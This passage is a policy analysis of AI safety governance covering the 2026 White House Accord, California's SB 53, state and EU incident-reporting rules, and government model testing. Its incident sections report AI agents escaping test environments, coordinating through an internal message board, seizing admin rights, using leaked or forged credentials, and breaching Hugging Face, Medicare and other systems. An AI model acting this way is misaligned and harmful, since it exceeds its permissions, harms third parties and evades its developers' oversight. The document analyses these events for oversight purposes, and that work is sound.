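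The researchers scored public evidence, so a company that received a zero on this scale may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reason to keep some details of their security secret. But a regulator relying on public documents could not have distinguished a well-guarded lab that disclosed nothing from a careless one. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies that make public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form others can verify.

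The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies' safety practices more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers were in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that exceeds human ability.

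The White House study measures whether companies did what they promised, while the Index has experts grade whether what companies do is good enough. This difference explains how OpenAI could score 83% in the study and a C+ in the Index. The Index grades depend more on judgement, and the institute has a known position on AI policy. Even so, both the study and the Index found wide differences between companies that had signed similar promises.

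### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Nearly two dozen executives attended the lunch, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in 2023, did not sign the accord.

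The Accord describes four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. It originally set no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The White House announced the dates in a statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Layer | What each company should do | Date agreed on 3 December |
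|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
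| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply, and each company has its own standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. None of the four layers sends a report to the government or the public.

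Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and parts of it are worded more weakly than an ordinary promise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by Connor Martin, points to the phrase "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Because this phrase only states a belief, a company cannot break it. However, the passages quoted in ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* include a firmer sentence near the end, which critics who dismiss the whole text as "should" overlook. In it, the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

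The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, followed on 4 October. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, and two other officials. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline. Ferguson's double role could strengthen the Accord, because the FTC could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, or weaken it, because he would be acting against companies whose cooperation his task force needs.

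#### The case for self-policing

The labs know most about how their models fail, and a detailed statute written in 2026 might require tests that are useless by 2028. Companies that meet regularly could revise a standard in weeks. Before the Accord, Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that research alone might take decades to bring AI risk management to maturity. He recommended that companies treat their commitments like early versions of a product, which they release, try out and improve. Under the Accord, legislators could later write the methods that worked into law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered.

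AI companies that police themselves would still be subject to the law. *Slippery slop*, by former FTC chair Lina Khan, one of the fiercest opponents of self-policing, lists product liability, negligence, consumer protection and criminal law among the rules that already apply to them. Companies have reason to prevent disasters, because a lawsuit afterward could ruin them. They also sometimes act without being forced. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

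The administration can also point out that the Accord moved it towards outside scrutiny. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", Eastland reports, and officials had distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. After the signing, Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A Republican administration's endorsement of audits may make it easier for Congress to require them later.

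#### The critics' case

Martin used to work at the Treasury Department, negotiating security agreements with companies. The law required every agreement to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He finds promising ideas in the Accord but nothing that compels the companies to adopt them or changes their commercial incentives. A company will move money from improving its models to making them safer only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much. The labs are also under heavy financial pressure. Anthropic's leaked stock-market filing showed an operating loss of $8 billion for 2025.

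Other critics focus on what the text leaves out. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall, who objects that companies may define safety for themselves and face no stated consequences for breaches. Luiza Jarovsky, who studies AI governance, notes that the signatories left "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. Wheeler (2026) similarly argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can set the scope of their own oversight.

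Khan bases her objection on Meta's self-governance initiatives, which began around 2018 and which she argues served mainly to hold off government scrutiny. Jury trials later revealed that the company had concealed evidence that its products harmed children and teenagers. Meta's record shows that a company can build an elaborate oversight structure and still withhold the most important evidence, though it does not show that six other companies will do the same. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

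The liability argument is the weakest part of the case for self-policing, because lawsuits usually come after the harm and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay. The need for flexibility is a better argument, but it supports letting companies write the methods. Someone else could still check whether the companies follow them. The dates agreed in December make the Accord easier to check. On 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and would learn something even from a refusal.

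### Whether disclosure leads to safety

California's approach, which Ziosi and colleagues call "trust but verify", pairs company disclosure with public checks. The idea came from an earlier expert report to the governor. One of its main purposes is to produce evidence for later laws, so California's SB 53 could be useful even if the state never fines anyone.

A law that requires AI companies to disclose information will produce a lot of paperwork but do little for safety unless the companies disclose what matters, outsiders can understand it, and someone with influence acts on it.

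#### Will companies disclose what matters?

Before SB 53, AI developers had an uneven record of publishing safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit but missed its own May deadline for the final version. It released Grok 4 in July and did not publish a system card until August.

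SB 53 should prevent most delays of this kind because it requires developers to publish the report by the time they release the model. A company could still argue that a release labelled experimental, as Google's was in March, falls under the statute's exemption for development and evaluation. That argument looks weak if customers are using the model for ordinary work, but no court will rule on it until someone brings a case.

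A company can publish its report on time and still omit useful information, because the law requires it to summarise only the assessments that its framework calls for. If the company never planned to test for a danger, it has no assessment of that danger to summarise. Disclosure is therefore most useful to readers who already know what a report should cover.

#### Can outsiders understand it?

A dispute tested this in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, read the framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any such model. It alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without them.

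OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the capacity to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The case supports disclosure up to a point. A group with no inside access compared two public documents and raised a specific question within days, which would have been impossible if OpenAI had kept its framework private. But outsiders could not settle the question from the documents alone. They also needed to know what OpenAI's staff understood the clause to mean before the release, and how well the company's tests measured autonomy. A lab that writes its own rules should not get the benefit of every ambiguity in them, because that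 would give it a reason to write ambiguously. Contract law has long addressed this problem by letting courts read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks.

#### Will someone act on it?

The Midas Project could not have sued OpenAI under SB 53, because only California's Attorney General can seek penalties when a developer breaks its safety framework.

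Publicity can also put pressure on a company through customers, investors and staff, and there is good evidence that this sometimes works. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson (2020) studied the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which in 2009 began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious safety violations, generally when the penalty exceeded a cutoff, usually around $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff are much alike, so Johnson could compare what happened around each and attribute the difference to the publicity.

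After the agency issued a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release. Employers seemed mainly to want to avoid costly reactions from their workers.

AI companies might not respond as strongly, for several reasons. The press releases announced violations that government inspectors had found and measured against fixed rules, whereas a transparency report contains what the company chose to include, measured against its own framework. The effect Johnson found also appeared among many similar local employers who might otherwise have escaped notice. Journalists already cover the handful of frontier labs daily, so one more critical story may change little. Customers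 who depend on the best available model may have no better alternative.

Workers might play a similar role in the AI industry. Researchers are scarce and can easily change companies, and many care about safety, so a lab could lose staff it cannot easily replace if the state publicly found it in violation. For this to work, the state would have to publish findings, which is different from collecting companies' reports.

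### When companies rewrite their frameworks

A developer that must follow its published framework can change its obligations by revising the framework. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. When they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They do not have to give advance notice or get approval.

Labs have already changed important promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted the third version of its safety framework, which dropped its promise to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. That promise had set Anthropic apart since 2023. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole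 industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports and a roadmap for safety work. Anthropic said that stopping alone while competitors continued could let less careful developers set the pace.

Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued in 2024 that critics should expect frameworks to change. He suggested that they look less at how rigorous a framework is and more at how often the company revises it, and whether the company lists its open questions and eventually resolves them. This is sensible advice for a young field, because a threshold that made sense for a 2023 model may not be useful for a 2026 one, and a lab that can never change its framework will commit to little in it.

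But revisions can also remove a promise just when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's original pledge to pause would have mattered most if rivals were moving ahead, and competition was among the company's reasons for dropping it. The company may have been right that pausing alone would not have made the world safer. Even so, a legislator who relied on the pledge in 2024, perhaps as a reason not to regulate, would have relied on something the company could withdraw.

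The published justification helps a reader tell these cases apart. If a lab lowers a requirement because new experiments showed that the danger was smaller, it can cite the experiments. If it does so because a competitor has released a similar model, the danger to the public may be as great as before or greater. A change made a week before a release that the old text would have blocked also deserves more suspicion than one made between models. Under SB 53, outsiders can see both versions and the company's reasons, so they can make this comparison, but they cannot reverse the change.

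## Reporting incidents to the government

Safety frameworks and transparency reports mostly cover what a developer plans to do and what it found before release. In an incident report, a developer tells the authorities that something has gone wrong. California requires frontier developers to file these reports, and New York and Illinois soon will too. No federal law requires them, as Random Lengths News notes in its article on a September order by California's governor.

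### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words. In the text of SB 53 that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
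- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

Apart from the deception clause, everything on the list requires harm that has already happened. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a lab's best model and nobody was hurt, the lab would not have to report it, even though it could never get the weights back. If a model stole $900 million from a bank, the theft would also fall short of the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk.

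The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for what it calls a "serious incident". One death qualifies, as does serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Companies must report such incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act, sets fixed deadlines for these reports and for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not list separately. Because the code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording, a company could argue that a breach that caused no serious harm is not a serious incident.

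| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | AI office of the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | When the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
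| EU code of practice | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

All three states also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports go to whichever authority can act on them, such as the police.

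California's word "discovers" leaves room for argument about who in a company must discover the incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leave less room, because the reporting period can start once the company has the facts, even if nobody senior has concluded that an incident occurred. In Illinois, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. New York's penalties are the same. Smaller frontier developers must also report in both states, but they don't face these penalties.

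The reports can contain little detail. California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The EU code calls for the chain of events, the victims and the company's response. Companies then provide updates at least every four weeks and a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. Neither list includes the date the company found out about the incident, although the reporting deadlines depend on it.

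The EU code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". No state requires developers to report near misses, and the code calls for data on them only in reports of actual serious incidents.

Odd behaviour in tests is more common still. In Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files about 56 times. The testers had built the scenarios to provoke this, so California officials would have learned little from 56 reports of it. But several times in 2026, tests reached systems that belonged to other people.

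### The incidents of 2026

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data sets. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into it during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later published a technical report tracing the problem back to May.

On 12 May an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note on an internal software service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the same service to reach the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On the same day, agents in an unrelated run created a repository on Hugging Face using credentials that the platform's users had accidentally made public. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the repository incident to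 the July break-in.

A security alert on 27 June led OpenAI's responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the software service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The responders then took the service offline. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way out.

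The agents seem to have been looking for answers to the test. They reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials. At that point, the company did not know who was responsible. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

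OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and announced the incident publicly on 21 July. In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) did not name any government body it had notified. A week later, it added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it was contacting the services' owners.

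#### Anthropic's evaluations

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that a configuration error had left test environments connected to the internet that should have been isolated. The article does not date the breaches, so an outsider cannot tell how long the organisations waited to hear about them.

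Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests also took place in July. The Institute is a government body, so officials could see the evidence before the developer did. SB 53 has no rule for that situation because it requires only the developer to report.

#### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's later disclosures

The longest known reporting delay involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent breached one of its data portals in June, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

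In late September OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau. It found this while reviewing its models' past behaviour, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June.

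A company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches, so comparing OpenAI's 19 disclosures with a competitor's smaller number gives only weak evidence of whose models behave better.

### Which incidents the laws would have covered

The published accounts of these cases describe no injuries and no losses close to $1 billion, so only the deception clause of California's definition could apply. New York and Illinois share that definition, so the result would be the same there once their laws are in force.

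| Incident | State definition | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguable, under the deception clause | Probably reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Breaches by three Claude models | Not reportable on the known facts | Probably reportable if any of the breaches was serious |
| Medicare portal | Not reportable on the known facts | Doubtful, given the minor effects |
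| SEC and Census Bureau websites | Not reportable on the known facts | Unlikely, unless there was a breach or serious harm |

The Hugging Face incident is the closest case. OpenAI's agents bypassed its network controls, and in June they had used a forged credential against one of its internal services. A regulator could call that deception. OpenAI could reply that bypassing controls is different from deceiving the people who set them up, and that the agents left notes to help one another, not to mislead staff.

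OpenAI could also cite the exception for tests designed to elicit the behaviour, but this argument is weaker. The clause describes models subverting their developer's controls, and OpenAI was testing whether its models would hack the targets it had set them. A cautious lawyer would have filed a report, though OpenAI could have defended not filing. The public cannot check whether it filed one, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests.

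The Claude breaches are easier to classify. The deception clause does not apply if the test environment was open to the internet by mistake, because the models did not have to deceive Anthropic to get out. This is perverse, because a lab with worse containment leaves its models less to subvert and is therefore less likely to have to report to the government.

Even if the law had clearly covered Hugging Face, it would not have made the news public any sooner. OpenAI noticed the agents' escape on 19 July and went public on 21 July. Counting from 19 July, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 22 July and California's on 3 August. Most of the delay came in the 11 days between the escape on 8 July and its discovery. A deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten that period, and it can even favour a company that monitors its models badly.

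### Why notice took time

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经, 2026). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. An alliance of small European technology companies complained about the authorities instead, describing Europe's response as silence, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

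Benifei's complaint doesn't show that OpenAI broke a rule. OpenAI had signed the code of practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so its report was due by the 25th, four days after the blog post. The Commission also had no power to fine anyone until 2 August. The complaint is stronger as a criticism of OpenAI's priorities, because a company with a public announcement ready could send the same text to the regulator an hour earlier.

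OpenAI attributes the delay before 19 July to information not reaching the right people. In its technical report, the company acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board. This is believable, since warnings often get lost between teams at large companies. It is also a reason to prefer the New York and Illinois wording, under which a company cannot easily delay its reporting deadline by failing to pass a warning to senior staff.

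After 21 July, OpenAI's reason was that it wanted to finish investigating. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. OpenAI promised a full technical report after a review with outside advisers. An unfinished investigation is a poor reason to delay a basic notice, although it is a good reason to hold back a detailed account, which could be wrong or help other attackers. Hugging Face published its own disclosure while it was still working out whether the intruder had reached customer data. Under the EU code, companies should record what they do not yet know, and all three states allow them to amend a report later.

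The Medicare delay is harder to judge. If OpenAI found the breach only in September, while going through old records, its monitoring was at fault. If someone at the company understood in June what had happened, the company waited about three months to tell a foreign government. A regulator would need the date of discovery to know which happened, but the reporting forms leave it out.

### Proposals for a wider definition

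On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI laws by 16 November. One change he wanted was to require developers to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hackings, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations could be the basis for a special legislative session.

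SB 53 sets a high bar for reporting incidents partly because it was a compromise. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the law that replaced it the following year relied on disclosure. Its drafters were thinking of catastrophes. Less than a year after the law took effect, the most alarming events in the industry were break-ins that hurt nobody, and the law hardly covered them.

The simplest change would be to delete the words about death and bodily injury from the clause on loss of control, but labs would then either send the state many trivial reports or decide for themselves which incidents mattered. The statute doesn't define loss of control, and an agent that leaves an unexpected note for another agent is arguably out of control.

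A definition based on effects would be easier to apply. A state could require a report whenever a developer's model enters someone else's computer system without permission. This would cover the Hugging Face incident, the Claude breaches and the Medicare portal, but not the 56 cases in Anthropic's sandbox if none of them reached systems outside the company. Nobody would have to judge whether the model had been deceptive. A second clause could cover the theft of model weights, even if no one had been hurt yet.

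This would still miss what happened at OpenAI in June, when agents took over a service inside the company's network. That may have been the most useful event for a regulator to know about, because there were still almost two weeks to prevent the next break-in. It was also the kind of event a company would least like to report, since nobody outside had noticed and reporting it would raise questions about the company's security.

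### Punishment and candour

People have a reason to leave things out of a report that can lead to a penalty, but ruling out penalties may let a careless company escape the consequences by confessing. Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The next year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme, which became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In 1976 the FAA handed it to NASA to run, expecting pilots to be more open with an agency that could not punish them.

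Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send reports voluntarily. NASA removes details that could identify the sender, puts the reports in a public database and sends alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA agrees not to use the reports for enforcement. If it learns of a violation some other way, it will still make a finding, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they sent a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. The violation must also have been inadvertent, must be their first in five years, and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. Accidents have a separate, compulsory reporting system.

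AI labs would meet some of these conditions. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have wanted their models to attack strangers, so the events were largely inadvertent, though letting a test continue after an alert was a decision. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in publicly two days after noticing the activity, so it would have met a ten-day limit. But the break-in would not qualify for protection because it did actual damage to a third party, which makes it closer to an accident than a near miss. The events of May and June fit better. If OpenAI had been able to report them confidentially, other labs could have checked whether their own agents were leaving test environments through the same kind of software.

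Most AI incident-reporting rules do not provide a neutral recipient for reports. In Illinois, reports go directly to the Attorney General, who also brings the lawsuits. In New York, the office that receives them must consider forwarding them to the Attorney General. California's emergency office comes closest to NASA's role in aviation safety reporting because it cannot sue, but SB 53 contains no promise that prosecutors will not use the reports it receives. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though this is much less than a waiver of penalties. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this principle with European data-breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, and leaves open whether it will hold in practice.

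Anonymity would be hardest to copy. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report about an AI agent escaping from a hacking test at a frontier lab could come from only a handful of companies, and people in the industry would soon guess which one. California's emergency office faces the same problem, because it must produce an anonymised summary of incidents each year from January 2027. If it has reviewed only one or two incidents, it will have to either leave out almost everything or give details that effectively identify the company.

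Aviation reporting schemes also protect individuals, who risk their own licence and often their own life, whereas an AI incident report comes from a company with legal support and financial interests. Waiving a penalty for a tired pilot who misread a chart is different from waiving one for a company that chose to save money on monitoring. A closer equivalent would protect the engineer who reports that a model escaped, but still allow the company to be penalised for ignoring the report.

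The state laws already encourage disclosure to some extent. Under SB 53, an incident is not in itself a violation, but hiding a reportable one is. A report could still reveal that the company broke its own safety framework, which is a violation, and the subpoena California sent OpenAI after its disclosures shows that openness carries legal risk. Legislators could reduce that risk for near misses by having companies report them to a body that cannot sue, while keeping the compulsory system for break-ins and injuries. Victims could still claim compensation, as airline passengers can. Such a scheme would depend on labs believing that the protection would survive a change of governor or bad publicity.

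## Tests run by government bodies

When a government tests a model itself, public employees choose the tasks, run the model and mark the results. They don't have to accept the company's choice of what to measure, whereas an incident report reaches the government only if a company notices an incident and decides that it qualifies. The testers may still depend on the company for which version of the model they get, how long they have with it and what records they receive.

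AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes how the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The agency can buy the cars from a dealer. A government can also buy access to an AI model that is on sale, but it usually needs legal authority or the developer's consent to test a model before release, without its filters, or with access to its internal workings.

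### What each level of access can check

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) details how a tester's access limits what a test can find. With "black-box" access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. "White-box" access lets the tester examine the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers the documents, data and code behind it. The table adds two levels that matter in today's government programmes: access to a version without safeguards and access to records of the model's reasoning and actions.

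| Access | What the tester can do | Claims it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Send any input and read the output | The safeguards stop misuse |
| Safeguards removed | Ask the same questions without filters or trained refusals | The model cannot do a dangerous thing |
| Reasoning traces and logs | Read how the model worked and what it did | The model behaves as intended; nothing reportable happened |
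| Weights and internals | Inspect the model's internal state, attack it more efficiently, retrain it | The model has no hidden dangerous ability; it behaves as intended |
| Staff and documents | Interview people, read internal tests, approvals and training records | The company followed its own procedure; nothing reportable happened |

A tester who can only query a model and read its answers, known as black-box access, can find bad outputs but cannot show that none exist, because there are too many possible inputs to try. A developer that knows the questions in advance can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Even so, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries produce evidence about the actual system, and the tester can keep writing new ones. Black-box access is particularly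 well suited to testing claims about safeguards, since most real attackers have no better access.

Testing a model with its safeguards on is much less useful for finding out what the model knows. If a model refuses to tell an official how to grow a dangerous virus, the official learns that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have answered. CAISI, the US testing centre, therefore often gets models from developers with their safeguards reduced or removed. The answers matter even if the public will only use the model with safeguards, because safeguards can fail. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training almost completely by training it further on a small number of harmful examples.

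A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while it works through a task. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told AP that older methods would check only whether an agent booked the right flight and would miss a huge mistake it made along the way. Traces can be inaccurate, because models' explanations of their decisions often do not match how they reached them. Government testers also have full logs only of their own tests, not of ordinary use.

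Access to the weights lets a tester calculate how a small change in each part of an input would change the output, and use that to search for inputs that make the model fail. The search is harder with text than with images, because words cannot change by tiny degrees, but it finds strings of apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to try. Researchers used this method on a model with public weights to develop some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2.

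A tester with the weights can also retrain the model slightly to see whether a suppressed ability comes back, or examine its internal state. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. By questioning the model, a tester can only collect examples in which it did not. If a program cannot determine from the model's internal state whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers. Similar methods might detect evaluation awareness that a model never states. These methods are still immature, so finding nothing may only mean that the search was poor.

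Developers worry that model weights will leak. Casper and colleagues propose that testers either run their analyses remotely, through an interface that does not let them copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. On-site work has a precedent in nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

Testing a model cannot show whether a committee approved its release before or after the launch. To find that out, an official needs to read documents and question people. Documents can also show how a company uses its own models. On 30 November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a letter to the prime minister that drew on data from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Inc. Russia, the data showed that Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research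 tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. AISI could not have learned this by questioning Claude. However, many of the letter's figures are the developers' own internal estimates, and AISI would need the underlying records to verify them.

### The United States: agreements and a classified review

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, objected that the full text of the agreements was not public and that the announcement named no consequences for a company that ignored the results. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements allow tests in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies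 take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By October the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its published evaluations carry the older name.

President Trump created a second, separate route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed several departments to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

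The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, has the central role. After consulting other officials, its director decides which models the order covers, based on a classified test of hacking ability. A model that was exceptionally good at biology but poor at hacking would not be covered. The order also says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release.

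In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. A 30-day review would give evaluators about 21 working days, just over the 20 that independent evaluators say they often need. The Service also noted that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

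Officials presented the finished framework to leading companies at the White House in August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents, citing people familiar with the process and other news reports. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, which leaves out the downloadable Chinese models that worry Washington most. Officials from various parts of the administration run the reviews, and companies should submit models nearly ready for launch. The framework also reportedly limits employees' access to their own company's model during the review.

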